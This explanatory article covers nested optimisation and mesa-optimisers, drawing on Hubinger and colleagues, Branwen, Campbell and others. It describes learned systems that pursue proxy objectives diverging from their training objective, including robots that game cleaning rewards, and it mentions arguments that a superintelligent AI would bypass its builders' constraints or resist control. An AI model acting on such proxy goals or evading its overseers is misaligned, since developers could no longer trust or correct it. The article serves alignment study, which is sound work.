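# Nested optimisers: how optimisation processes produce further optimisers, and whether the inner ones keep the outer objective

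## What it means for one optimiser to produce another

An optimiser is a process that searches among possibilities for those that score well on some objective. For example, a route-planning program compares delivery routes and keeps the shortest. Natural selection is also an optimiser in a loose sense, because the descendants of the organisms that reproduce most come to fill the population. Some optimisers produce further optimisers. Natural selection produced human brains, which make their own plans. Market competition bankrupts some firms, and the survivors employ planners. Training an artificial neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, may produce a network that runs its own search whenever someone uses it.

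The *outer optimiser* is the process that produces another optimiser, and the *inner optimiser* is its product. The *outer objective* is what the outer optimiser selects for, such as reproductive success, solvency or low training error. The *inner objective* is the standard that the inner optimiser applies in its own search. The two may not match. Evolution selects for reproductive success, yet people use contraception, and a sales team can hit every target while the firm goes bankrupt. Most of the current vocabulary comes from AI safety research, but the idea is older and developed in the psychology and philosophy of knowledge.

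### What counts as an optimiser

Definitions of optimisation differ, and many disputes depend on which one a writer is using. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, broadly defines an optimisation process as one that hits small targets in a large space of possibilities. Car parts put together at random would almost never make something that travels, so a process that reliably produces cars is optimising. Evolution and human intelligence both fit this definition, though Yudkowsky grants that neither has consistent preferences and that calling them optimisation processes is an approximation.

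In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) count a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally through candidates (outputs, plans, strategies) for ones that score high on an objective function, the rule that gives each candidate its score. The system must also represent that function explicitly. This definition depends on how the system works internally. Behaviour alone cannot settle whether something is an optimiser, because any object can be described as maximising something. A bottle cap, for example, scores perfectly on the objective "1 for doing what it in fact does, 0 otherwise", but we learn nothing about the cap from describing it this way.

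Evan Hubinger acknowledged on the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimisation is "notoriously difficult to define", and mentioned rival accounts by the alignment researcher Alex Flint and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who attributes goals to a thing when doing so helps to predict it. Taken literally, the strict definition excludes natural selection, because no gene pool contains a representation of fitness. Hubinger and colleagues still call evolution an optimiser as a first approximation, but warn that the analogy does not hold up under close scrutiny. They also leave open whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have coherent goals. A workable compromise is to apply the definition leniently to outer optimisers, because their products show that they can select, and strictly to inner ones, because the question there is whether the system does any search internally.

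### Caps, dams, thermostats and chess programs

The strict reading separates four things that people often confuse. One is an object that was optimised but does not itself optimise, such as the bottle cap. A designer searched possible closures for one that would hold water, and the search ended before the cap existed. Hubinger and colleagues put most image-classifying networks in the same category, because training reduces their error but the networks do not generally search for anything.

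A beaver building a dam is a different case, because it follows a long procedure that may branch according to circumstances. But a procedure can contain no search, however elaborate it is. The beaver did not work out dam-building itself and, as Yudkowsky points out, could not work out how to build a beehive. Natural selection did the searching, and the beaver carries out the stored solution.

A thermostat is what engineers call a feedback controller. It holds a target temperature, say 20 degrees, measures the room and switches the heating on when the reading drops below the target. But it doesn't compare alternative actions. If it were connected to an air conditioner by mistake, it would keep chilling a cold room indefinitely, because its only response to a low reading is to switch on whatever it is connected to.

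A chess program does compare candidates. It lists the legal moves, follows each through the possible replies, scores the resulting positions and plays the move that leads to the best one. The candidates and the score are both explicit in the code. Many chess programs also have an opening book, a table of first moves that people or earlier computations worked out. The program carries out this stored solution while the game stays in the book, and starts to search when the game leaves it. An opponent who sees only the moves cannot tell when the program switched. It is similarly difficult to tell from the behaviour of brains, firms and neural networks whether they are searching or carrying out stored solutions.

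### A maze with a moving reward

A T-maze is a corridor that ends in a left arm and a right arm, with food in one of them. Gwern Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes training a network on a T-maze where the rewarded side occasionally switches at random. In the simplest version of such a task, the food stays on one side for twenty attempts, then a coin toss decides its side for the next twenty.

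The designer supplies a *reward function*, a rule that scores how good each event is for a learning agent. Here it gives 1 for reaching the food and 0 for anything else, and the agent learns to obtain more reward. It learns by *gradient descent*, a procedure that calculates whether slightly increasing each of the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers) would raise or lower the error, which here means missed food. The procedure then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process many thousands of times.

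A network that always turns left finds the food 20 times in half the runs and never in the other half, an average of 10. Turning at random also averages 10, and no fixed habit can do better when a coin toss decides which side has the food. A network with memory can try one side, then stay if it finds food and switch if it does not. This scores 20 in half the runs and 19 in the rest, an average of 19.5. Branwen's example uses a recurrent network, which carries an internal memory from one step to the next and so can keep track of which side has the food.

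The network now changes at two speeds. Gradient descent alters its parameters between runs. Within a run, only its memory changes, yet its choices get better. Large language models do something similar when a prompt contains a few worked examples, such as English words with their French equivalents, and the model correctly translates a new word. Researchers call this *in-context learning*, which means that a trained model improves at a task from examples in its input, with no change to its parameters.

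Whether the maze network contains an inner optimiser depends on how it gets to 19.5. It might estimate the reward from each arm and choose the higher, which is a very small search. It might examine every possible sequence of future attempts and outcomes, though Branwen notes that this calculation quickly becomes intractable. Or training might have reduced all of this to a rule such as "change sides after *n* failures" (in the simplest maze, one failure is enough). Branwen compares that outcome to compiling a program, because the heavy computation is spread over many training runs and leaves a rule that takes little computation to apply. A network with such a rule still learns where the food is in each run, but it resembles a thermostat more than a chess program, so learning within a run does not prove that the network is searching. In this maze, the rule and the comparison of estimates lead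 to the same choices, so an observer would have to change the task or look inside the network to tell them apart.

### The two loops as one formula

Where the network does search, the arrangement is what mathematicians call a bilevel problem, with one maximisation inside another:

$$\max_{\theta}\; J_{\text{outer}}\big(b^{*}(\theta)\big) \quad\text{where}\quad b^{*}(\theta)=\arg\max_{b}\, J_{\text{inner}}(b;\theta)$$

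Here θ stands for the parameters, which gradient descent sets and which stay fixed during a run, and *b* is a way of behaving within the run, such as "keep going right". The inner loop picks the *b* that scores highest on J_inner, the network's own standard, and this choice is written *b\**(θ). The outer loop scores only *b\**(θ), by the average amount of food it collects over the training runs, and adjusts θ to raise that average. The notation follows a DeepMind team led by Max Jaderberg, whom Branwen quotes. The team's game-playing agents learned from internal rewards during matches, while a slower process selected among the agents according to who won.

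The formula is an idealisation. A network with twenty attempts and a small memory will often miss the true maximum, and a network that only follows a switching rule has no J_inner. Hubinger and colleagues therefore use the neutral term "learned algorithm" for whatever training produces.

Even so, the formula shows where a mismatch can arise, because J_inner affects the outer score only through *b\**. Suppose the feeder in the maze clicks whenever it releases food, and one network has learned to score the arms by food and another by clicks. Both pick the same behaviour in every training run, so they earn the same outer score and gradient descent has no difference to act on. In a maze where an empty feeder also clicks, they behave differently. A *proxy* is a quantity, like the clicks, that correlated with the outer objective during selection but may diverge from it later.

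*Inner alignment* is agreement between the inner objective and the outer objective, including in situations that selection never tested. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish it from outer alignment, which is agreement between the outer objective and what the designers wanted. If the designers of the maze wanted a network that maps its surroundings, a network whose only objective is to get food would be inner-aligned but would not have the objective they wanted. Hubinger and colleagues add that once training stops, the outer objective no longer influences what the network does. The network's actions then depend on its internal workings, so any proxy objective it learned in training continues to guide them.

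They call an inner optimiser that is a trained network a *mesa-optimiser*, using *mesa* as the opposite of *meta*. A meta-optimiser is a system whose assigned task is optimisation, such as one that tunes the settings of gradient descent, and it sits a level above the ordinary training process. A mesa-optimiser sits a level below, and arises because searching happens to help with whatever task the network is trained on. The word refers to the whole network, not to a smaller agent inside it. The maze example fits partly in both categories, since its designer chose a task that rewards learning. Engineers call that kind of training *meta-learning*. They train a system across many tasks so that it picks up each new one faster, and they expect the result to be a learner. Networks that engineers train for something else, such as predicting text, are the harder case.

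### How the idea developed

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, described nested selection long before it became a concern in neural networks. He set out the basis in 1960 and restated it in a paper published posthumously in *Evolution and Cognition* (1997). He claimed that all genuine gains in knowledge come from trying variations blindly and keeping the ones that work. In his account, organisms have shortcuts that spare them some of these trials, but earlier blind trials produced the shortcuts. Each shortcut also contains its own trial process, which substitutes for physical trial and error in the world or for "the life-and-death winnowing of organic evolution".

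Gary Cziko's *Without Miracles* illustrates the point with a blind man trying to find his way out of a strange house. He can grope along the walls, but he may fall down the stairs. With a cane he still searches blindly, but he can detect the stairs by tapping instead of falling. Campbell called this vicarious selection, and in 1974 he arranged its forms in a hierarchy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* lists ten levels, from bacteria that search for food without memory, through habit, visually guided thought and language, up to science. Cziko counts eleven because he includes genetic adaptation at the bottom. The nesting can also go beyond two loops. In Francis Heylighen's summary for the Principia Cybernetica Web, a selector that has survived selection can itself vary and be selected by another selector at a higher level.

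Not everything on Campbell's list is an optimiser. Instinct, for example, is a stored solution. His claim that blind trials underlie all thought is also very hard to test, as he admitted, and Cziko reports that Campbell did no psychological research to support it. Campbell was mainly concerned with knowledge, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that the later mechanisms are more efficient than the earlier ones but not necessarily more accurate.

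On the last day of 2003, Wei Dai asked the mailing list SL4, "Why are we not faithful servants of our genes?" The message, which Dai later republished as *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary Argument for AI*, describes two things that evolution had provided to keep people reproducing. One was inborn desire, which birth control bypasses. The other was a set of beliefs absorbed in childhood, such as belief in a God who wants people to be fertile, but since the printing press rival ideas have spread too fast for those beliefs to last. Dai thought that a superintelligent machine would bypass its builders' constraints just as easily. Hardly anyone noticed the argument at the time. Dai guesses that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, reinvented it around 2016.

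Yudkowsky's article *Optimization daemons*, written for the online encyclopedia Arbital, probably dates from 2016, according to LessWrong. It argues that heavy optimisation pressure on a system can produce a new optimiser, a "daemon" of the old one, and that humans are daemons of natural selection in this sense. Yudkowsky thought the pressure in AI systems at the time was too weak to produce daemons. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues proposed the term "mesa-optimiser" instead, because they thought the associations of "daemon" with humans and evolution were misleading, and it became the usual term.

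Branwen's essay takes the broadest view. It fits firms, bodies, brains and meta-learning into one pattern, in which slow but reliable feedback, such as bankruptcy or death, constrains a fast but fallible inner process. A company may use its number of daily users to guide decisions, for example, but it eventually has to make a profit. Inner processes may also learn better ones, adding further levels. But Branwen counts the body's self-regulation among the inner processes, and the control of body temperature looks much more like a thermostat than a chess program. If each level must be shown to perform an actual search, four nested "optimisers" could easily become two.

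Hubinger and colleagues built their analysis of trained networks around two questions that also apply to brains and firms. The first is when an outer optimiser produces something that itself searches, and when it produces only useful habits and simple controls like thermostats. The second is what the inner search, if there is one, optimises for.

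## Theory: why an optimisation process would build another one

Natural selection, market competition and gradient descent have no foresight, so they produce an inner optimiser only if systems that search score better than systems that carry out stored behaviour, and if small improvements can lead from stored behaviour to search. The main theoretical argument that search scores better starts from how little information a final result contains.

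### One bit for a lifetime of decisions

*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. Over the years its staff make millions or billions of decisions about whom to hire, which shops to rent and what to advertise, but they get only one bit of information at the end. If the firm fails, nobody can tell from the bankruptcy alone whether the cause was the accountant, the location of the headquarters or a war abroad. Computer scientists call this the credit assignment problem. Selection can solve it by brute force, because across many firms the good decisions turn up more often among the survivors. But this takes a great many bankruptcies, and it works only if something copies the survivors' decisions reliably.

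One bit is also the most that a pass-or-fail result can provide. If success has probability *s*, the average information in the result is

$$H(s) = -s\log_2 s-(1-s)\log_2(1-s)$$

This equals 1 bit when *s* is 0.5 but about 0.08 bits when *s* is 0.99, so whether a firm survives is much less informative in a market where almost all do.

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) applies the same reasoning to language models. These models first learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in existing text. Each token supplies at most 16 bits of information early in training and perhaps 3 bits later. Developers then use reinforcement learning, or training from rewards. A model may write more than 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a checker marks its answer right or wrong, so it receives less than 0.0001 bits per token.

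An experiment in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* supports this estimate indirectly. The researchers gave an 8-billion-parameter model about 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each, so at one bit per attempt the model could absorb at most about 320,000 bits. When they froze the model and trained only a small add-on with 3 million parameters, the add-on learned as well as the full model did. When they trained on large sets of written examples instead, where every token carries information, small add-ons ran out of capacity and fell behind.

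A process that scores only final results can still select systems that score intermediate steps. An animal with hunger and pain gets feedback on each meal and each injury, thousands of times before it reproduces once. Natural selection had to produce hunger only once for it to guide every later meal. Each generation gives selection only a few bits of information, which are more useful for shaping a learner and the standard it applies than for shaping individual decisions about what to eat.

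Researchers disagree about how much the intermediate feedback helps. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared automatic graders for mathematical solutions. Graders trained on judgements of each step were better at picking out correct solutions than graders trained on outcomes, at every amount of data tested. But *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proved that the gap is limited. Learning from outcomes is statistically no harder, "up to polynomial factors" in the number of steps, because a learner can estimate the value of each step from total rewards, much as a shopper with enough receipts can work out the price of each item from the totals.

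Those factors can be large. In the bound that Jia and colleagues derive, keeping the same accuracy over ten times as many steps can take up to a thousand times as many runs. The proof also assumes that the data cover the situations a good strategy would lead to. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) constructs cases with one faulty step hidden among *n* and finds that outcome feedback needs about *n*/ln *n* times as many examples, which is 6.7 times for 20 steps and 21.7 times for 100. If the same formula held for a life of a million decisions, the factor would be about 72,000. So selection on outcomes can in principle find good behaviour without any inner learner, but the amount of data it needs grows quickly with the number of decisions in a life.

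### Slow and true, fast and possibly wrong

Intermediate feedback is fast but, as Branwen warns, it can be wrong. For example, a firm's daily users may increase while it heads for bankruptcy. In statistical terms, bankruptcy is a slow, unbiased signal with high variance, while user numbers are a fast but biased one. Error from variance averages out over enough cases, so although a good firm sometimes fails through bad luck, good firms as a group survive more often. Bias doesn't average out, so a firm that optimises for the wrong quantity only gets better at producing it as its data grow. A slow outer check therefore remains useful even when a fast inner process does most of the learning.

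The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) similarly argues against judging a training signal only by how many bits it supplies. Predicting text supplies a lot of information, but most of it concerns "the wrong loss", because the model doesn't need to guess each word of an old forum comment. The little information in a pass-or-fail reward all concerns success at the task. The post notes that reinforcement learning can bring large gains in as few as ten updates. Training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well, even though it gives feedback on every token.

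The post calls its explanation speculative and assumes that the reward measures exactly what the designers want. It also acknowledges that sparse rewards work only on a model that is already strong, and could never teach a language from scratch. Both signals act on the model from outside, so this case illustrates the trade-off but doesn't show that it produces an inner optimiser.

### A ladder of methods

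Branwen ranks learning methods by how much they use of the chain from a network's parameters through its decisions to the outcome. Evolution strategies use the least. The programmer makes many copies of a network with small random changes to the parameters, lets each copy play a whole game, then shifts the original towards the changes that scored well, without identifying which moves helped. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used this method to match a standard one on most of a set of Atari video games, but needed between 3 and 10 times as much data.

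The standard method was one of the policy gradient methods, which evaluate individual decisions. Branwen quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's account of a program that learned the video game Pong. If the program plays 100 games of 200 decisions each and wins 12, the method marks all 2,400 decisions in the won games as good and the 17,600 in the lost games as bad, then adjusts the parameters to make the good ones more likely. It wrongly marks a good return in a lost game as bad, but such errors cancel out over enough games. Karpathy's program played roughly 200,000 games before it was slightly better than the built-in opponent.

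PILCO, at the top of the ladder, learns a model of how its surroundings respond and plans inside that model. It can trace the effect of each parameter through the predicted events to the predicted reward. PILCO learns to balance a pole on a moving cart in about 10 attempts, while policy gradients can struggle to do so in 10,000. But PILCO requires too much computation to handle tasks much more complex than the pole. Branwen therefore has no single task on which to compare all three methods, and the figures give only a rough idea of how much they differ.

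Evolution strategies can also have an advantage over policy-gradient methods in long games. Salimans and colleagues point out that every action in a policy-gradient method adds randomness, so the noise in the gradient estimate grows almost in proportion to the length of the game. In evolution strategies, the noise does not depend on length. Programmers can reduce the noise in policy gradients by giving distant rewards less weight or by training the system to predict future reward, but both methods may introduce bias.

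*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reports such a reversal in language models with up to 8 billion parameters. The task was to combine given numbers into a target, such as 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3, and the reward depended only on the complete response. Evolution strategies raised one 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 10.0% to 60.5%, while the best policy-gradient run reached 32.5%. They also beat policy-gradient methods on the other six models, and needed only 30 altered copies per round, whereas earlier work on far smaller networks had used 10,000 or more.

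*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) objects that most of this work used a single dataset and did not check thoroughly what the models lost. It reports that training with evolution strategies damages earlier abilities. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that models trained with evolution strategies solve more problems than policy-gradient models when both get several tries, though policy-gradient models remain strong on the first try.

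A likely reason for the success is that the models had already learned most of what they needed from text. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) cites evidence that only a few directions among the billions of parameters matter at this stage, so a few random changes are enough to find a good one. The feedback argument is therefore stronger the more a system has to learn.

### When learning pays

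A simple calculation shows how the benefit of learning depends on the environment. Suppose a life consists of 100 choices between two arms. One arm has food at every choice and the other never does, and the good arm is the left one in a share *p* of lives, where *p* is at least 0.5. An animal that always goes left eats 100*p* times on average. Another animal tries left first and switches after a failure. It eats 100 times when the left arm is good and 99 times when it is not, an average of 100 − (1 − *p*). The advantage of learning is

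$$\big[100-(1-p)\big]-100p = 99(1-p)$$

The advantage of learning is 49.5 meals when *p* is 0.5, 9.9 when it is 0.9 and 0.99 when it is 0.99. Learning is a net benefit if the memory and the machinery for switching use up less than that. If they use up the equivalent of five meals per life, for example, learning is a net benefit as long as *p* is below about 0.95. With *T* choices the advantage is (*T* − 1)(1 − *p*), so an animal that chooses only once gains nothing by learning.

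In this example a single failure reveals the good arm. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, analysed a version with noise. One arm always pays 0. The other has an average payoff μ that stays fixed for a lifetime of *T* choices but differs between lives, with a mean of −1 and a spread of σ_p. Each payoff also varies randomly around μ, with a spread of σ_l. The best strategy is to try the uncertain arm *n* times and then settle on whichever arm looks better, where the best *n* is

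$$n^{*}=\arg\max_n\Big(-n+\mathbb{E}\big[(T-n)\,\mu\;p(\hat{\mu}>0)\big]\Big)$$

Each trial lowers the animal's total reward by 1 on average. Each of the remaining *T* − *n* choices adds μ if the animal's estimate μ̂ is positive, and 0 otherwise.

The best strategy changes abruptly at a threshold, from exploring to never trying the uncertain arm. Fixed behaviour is best when lives are much alike, as in the simpler calculation, but also when lives differ a lot and the payoffs are so noisy that the animal would learn too late to benefit. Longer lives shift the threshold in favour of learning. Neural networks that Lange and Sprekeler trained on the task followed the same pattern, though near the threshold some learned to explore while others with the same training never did. So an outer optimiser may fail to produce a learner even where a learner would do slightly better.

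### Conditions that favour an inner search

Learning which arm has food may require nothing more than a switching rule. Hubinger and colleagues ask when training would produce a network that searches, and their most developed answer concerns the variety of the task. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. The outer optimiser has *P* bits to spend and the environment has *N* kinds of situation, each needing different behaviour. Building a system that can apply *x* bits of search in each situation costs the outer optimiser *f*(*x*) bits, and it spreads what is left over the *N* situations as stored behaviour. The best amount of inner search is

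$$x^{*}=\arg\max_x\left(\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x\right)$$

Suppose each bit of inner search takes 10 bits to build. With one situation, storing the answer is better, because those 10 bits would improve behaviour by 10 bits rather than one. With 1,000 situations, the same 10 bits would improve each stored behaviour by only 0.01 bits, while one bit of search would improve behaviour by a full bit in every situation. Search becomes worthwhile once *N*, the number of situations, exceeds 10. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, including that situations have nothing in common and that a search procedure takes the same number of bits to build however varied the environment is.

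A biological model of learning, which needn't involve search, supports the same conclusion. In *Environmental complexity favors the evolution of learning*, Dridi and Lehmann (2015) showed that learning can evolve without environmental change between generations if there are too many situations to store a response for each. Biologists had generally held that learning evolves only if the environment changes between generations yet stays predictable within a life. In the model, an animal has a fixed number of memory slots, and evolution decides how many hold inborn responses and how many the animal can refill. With 10 slots and 1,000 possible situations, inborn responses cover 1% of the situations. But if the animal meets only two situations at a time, for long stretches, 10 refillable slots will nearly always hold the responses it currently needs.

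Hubinger and colleagues also expect search to appear where the outer optimiser favours compact solutions. A list of every turn through a long maze takes a lot of space, but a short program can find a path through any maze. A strong enough preference for short descriptions could therefore produce a general path-finder even if training used only one maze. Brains face this kind of pressure because natural selection acts on DNA, which specifies the brain only indirectly. Gradient descent sets each connection in a network directly, so it lacks this source of pressure, although neural networks tend towards simple solutions for other reasons. Predicting people may also encourage search, because people plan, and a network that can represent planning may be able to use the same machinery to plan for itself.

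Whether a network learns to search also depends on what it can compute and what training can find. A table that stores a separate answer for every input will never search, but a large network with memory can keep intermediate results and build on them. Gradient descent moves in small steps, most of which have to improve performance, so it may never reach a complete search algorithm if a partial one doesn't help. Designers can also reduce the need for a learned search by programming one in or by restricting the system to a narrow task.

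Time also matters, because a penalty on slow answers favours stored behaviour, which training can work out in advance. In 2019 developers typically spent vastly more computation on training a model than on running it, and Hubinger and colleagues thought this favoured stored rules. The balance has since shifted towards running the model. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the language model DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, and a version from May 2025 used about 23,000. A model that writes this much before answering has more time to search and can use its own text as memory, so two of the conditions now favour inner search much more than they did in 2019.

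### When another level is worth its cost

The gains from adding levels of learning may stop, although Branwen expects each further level to bring some. In the two-arm example, the animal that switches after a failure already averages at least 99.5 meals out of 100. A second level that improved the switching rule could add at most half a meal per life, so it would be worth having only if it used almost no extra resources.

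A second level helps only if different lives need different rules. Suppose that in a share *r* of lives the food changes sides after every choice, and is equally likely to start on either side. The switching animal is then always one step late and eats at most once. A more elaborate animal starts with the same rule but begins to alternate after two failures in a row. It eats 98 times in these lives and loses nothing in the others, where two failures in a row never happen. The second level therefore adds about 97.5*r* meals per life on average, which is nearly 49 meals if half of all lives are like this and just under one meal if 1% are.

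But the elaborate animal may not have a second level. "Switch after a failure, and alternate after two in a row" is a single rule that selection could store whole. Like the compiled rule in the maze, this is *amortisation*, or doing the heavy computation in advance. Branwen distinguishes it from memorising answers, because the system learns an efficient way to work out new ones. Almost any gain from a further level can be amortised if the outer process has encountered each kind of environment often enough, but a real search keeps its advantage in new situations.

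The game-playing program AlphaZero uses both methods. Its network learns to predict the results of earlier searches through possible moves, so it can evaluate a position without searching. The program still searches from that position, and the network then learns from the improved result. In tic-tac-toe, by contrast, a few simple rules give perfect play, so a search would add nothing.

Learning also gives way to fixed behaviour in biological models. In *Evolution of behavioral flexibility and the forming and breaking of habits*, selection can favour foragers that stop exploring and settle into habits. They take longer to settle when rewards are less predictable, and selection is less likely to favour habits when the environment changes rapidly. Similarly, the simulations in *A neural network model for the evolution of reconstructive social learning* tend to produce learners when the environment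 changes often or by large amounts. Lange and Sprekeler warn that a stored strategy tuned in training to one lifetime length may work badly at another.

Every level also takes time. If a level needs ten outcomes to evaluate one setting of the level below, two levels need 100 outcomes and three need 1,000, so a learner that makes 100 choices in its lifetime has too few for a third level. PILCO's heavy calculations similarly limit the ladder of methods. Theory therefore predicts a new optimiser only where the existing levels handle important differences badly and there is enough time to learn about those differences and use the result.

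### Selection, belief and wealth

Natural selection, the revision of beliefs and competition between traders can all follow the same equation, and some writers take this as a sign that they are one process. In the simplest model of selection, the replicator equation, a type with share *x_i* of the population and fitness *f_i* has a new share of

$$x_i' = x_i\,\frac{f_i}{\bar f}$$

where *f̄* is the average fitness. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising the probability of a hypothesis *H_i* after seeing evidence *E*, has the same form:

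$$P(H_i\mid E)=P(H_i)\,\frac{P(E\mid H_i)}{P(E)}$$

A type's share of the population corresponds to a hypothesis's probability, and the type's fitness corresponds to how strongly the hypothesis predicted the evidence. In a market, a trader's share of total wealth changes in the same way if everyone reinvests. In the following example, each case has two competitors that start with half each.

| Process | What the shares measure | Factor for A | Factor for B | New share of A |
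|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Population | 3 offspring | 1 offspring | 75% |
| Bayesian updating | Probability | 0.3 (chance of the evidence if A is true) | 0.1 (chance if B is true) | 75% |
| Market | Wealth | Capital grows 3-fold | Capital stays the same | 75% |

Branwen also includes gradient descent in the comparison, but the similarity is weaker because a gradient step adds to a parameter rather than multiplying a share.

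The equation helps to explain why selection is slow but persistent. A type that begins as one in a million and has a 1% advantage in fitness needs about 1,400 generations to reach half the population, but in a very large population it gets there. John O. Campbell (2016), in *Universal Darwinism as a process of Bayesian inference*, goes much further and concludes that natural selection is a process of Bayesian inference. (He is not the psychologist Donald Campbell, who described nested selection.)

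In *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009), the statistician Cosma Shalizi showed that Bayesian updating is a simple special case of the replicator equation. *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) and *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) also treat the replicator equation as the more general of the two. It is more general because fitness can depend on the rest of the population, as when a cheat does well only while cheats are rare, whereas the probability of some evidence under a hypothesis does not depend on how many people believe the hypothesis.

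*Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) also notes that the match holds only for infinite populations without mutation, and that many systems grow in proportion and compete for shares without inferring anything. Without mutation, the equation only changes the shares of types that already exist, so it cannot show how a planning brain or a searching network first arises. The equation also treats types with equal fitness identically, whatever happens inside them, just as gradient descent could not separate the maze network that scored food from the one that scored clicks.

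## Theory: whether the inner optimiser takes on the outer objective

Many inner objectives can produce the same behaviour in the situations an outer optimiser tests, so good results do not show which one a system has. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination.

### Three objectives with the same record

Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that trains in mazes where every door is red. It scores 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Suppose the door is also always at the northern end. An agent that seeks doors, one that seeks red objects and one that heads north would then all get full marks in training. They behave differently only in a new maze with a blue door at the southern end, a red chair in the middle and a dead end in the north.

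| Inner objective | Training mazes | New maze | Score in new maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a door | Goes to the red door | Goes to the blue door | 1 |
| Reach something red | Goes to the red door | Goes to the red chair | 0 |
| Reach the northern end | Goes to the red door | Goes to the dead end | 0 |

The two agents that score 0 navigate as competently as the one that scores 1, but they go to the wrong place.

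More training helps only if it includes situations where the candidates behave differently. A million more mazes with red doors in the north would leave all three agents tied. Sometimes the data show which objective is being scored, but selection still cannot favour the agent that pursues it. In another of Hubinger and colleagues' examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the agent scores when the lamp lights up. The delay shows that the score comes from the lamp. But an agent that maximises button presses and one that maximises lamplight both press the button as often as they can, so they earn the same score.

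The problem extends beyond agents in mazes. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that it can arise in any flexible model trained by gradient descent, including one that predicts the next word, because the inner objective and the training objective "only have to agree on the training data".

Developers can deliberately look for situations that separate the candidates, which is a form of adversarial training. Hubinger and colleagues expect this to get exponentially harder as the outer objective becomes more complex, if training finds objectives with short descriptions more easily. About a thousand binary descriptions are shorter than 10 bits, and about a million are shorter than 20. But one new situation can rule out many rivals. If each situation eliminated half of the remaining rivals, 20 situations would be enough for a million. The number of rivals therefore matters less than whether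 developers can find situations that separate them.

### Kinds of mismatch

Hubinger and colleagues call an inner optimiser *pseudo-aligned* if its objective agrees with the outer one on the training data but not reliably elsewhere. They describe three ways this can happen.

In *proxy alignment*, the system pursues something that correlated with the outer objective in training. For example, a cleaning robot might aim to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible. Its sweeping leaves floors clean as a side effect, until it gets a chance to scatter the dust and sweep again. Another robot might aim to collect dust in its vacuum cleaner. It cleans floors as a means to that end, until it discovers that it can vacuum the soil from a potted plant instead.

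In *approximate alignment*, the network cannot represent the outer objective exactly and has learned something close to it. In *suboptimality alignment*, the system behaves well because of its own mistakes. For example, a robot might have the objective of reducing the total amount of stuff in existence, and clean diligently because it wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. Its behaviour would get worse if it learned that the dirt still exists after cleaning.

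There are reasons to expect an inner optimiser to pursue a proxy even when the outer objective is learnable. Working out how each action affects a distant outcome takes a lot of computation, which a ready-made proxy avoids. People, for example, dislike pain without calculating its effect on their reproductive fitness, and there is a proof that the best reward to build into a learner can differ from fitness. A proxy may also have a shorter description, and it needs fewer working parts, so gradual training may produce it first and correct it only later. Hubinger and colleagues add that a penalty on slow answers discourages inner search but makes any search that does arise more likely to use a proxy that is quick to compute.

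### Missing a target and having a different one

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that a trained model almost never satisfies its objective exactly. They use a standard formula from statistics:

$$L(\hat f)-L(f^{*})=\text{optimisation error}+\text{estimation error}+\text{approximation error}$$

Here *L* is the average loss over the situations where the model will be used, *f̂* is the trained model and *f\** is the best possible one. Optimisation error arises because training stops before it finds the best parameters for its data. Estimation error arises because the data are a finite sample, and approximation error arises because no setting of the parameters reproduces *f\** exactly. None can be negative, and in practice all three are above zero, so an image classifier will always mislabel some images and a game-playing model will always make some poor moves.

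Some writers call this whole shortfall "inner misalignment", but that usage merges ordinary errors with the pursuit of a different objective. An image classifier that is wrong 2% of the time need not have an inner objective. Suppose one agent heads for doors but gets lost in 2 mazes out of 100, while another heads for red objects and fails in the 2 mazes that contain a red chair and a blue door. Both score 98. Better planning would help the first agent find the door, but it would only help the second reach the chair faster. To tell them apart, developers have to look at where the failures occur and whether the agent competently does something else instead.

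The two overlap in estimation error, because a finite sample can change what the model learns to look for. Maier and colleagues mention a vision model that has learned to associate foliage with insects and fails when an insect appears on an unusual background. They argue that strong optimisation can turn a small gap into a severe failure, and that developers should limit optimisation because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. But the formula proves only that a gap exists. The rest of the argument depends on separate mathematical results and on the assumption that capable agents tend to preserve themselves and resist control.

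### Adopting an objective or only knowing it

With enough varied training, the system has to end up containing information about the outer objective. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two ways it could then be robustly aligned. In *internal alignment*, training builds the outer objective itself into the system, so a maze agent would have the objective of reaching doors. In *corrigible alignment*, the system learns what the outer objective is as a fact about the world, and its own objective refers to that knowledge. A maze agent of this kind would have the objective of doing whatever scores well in the maze, and would learn that this means reaching doors.

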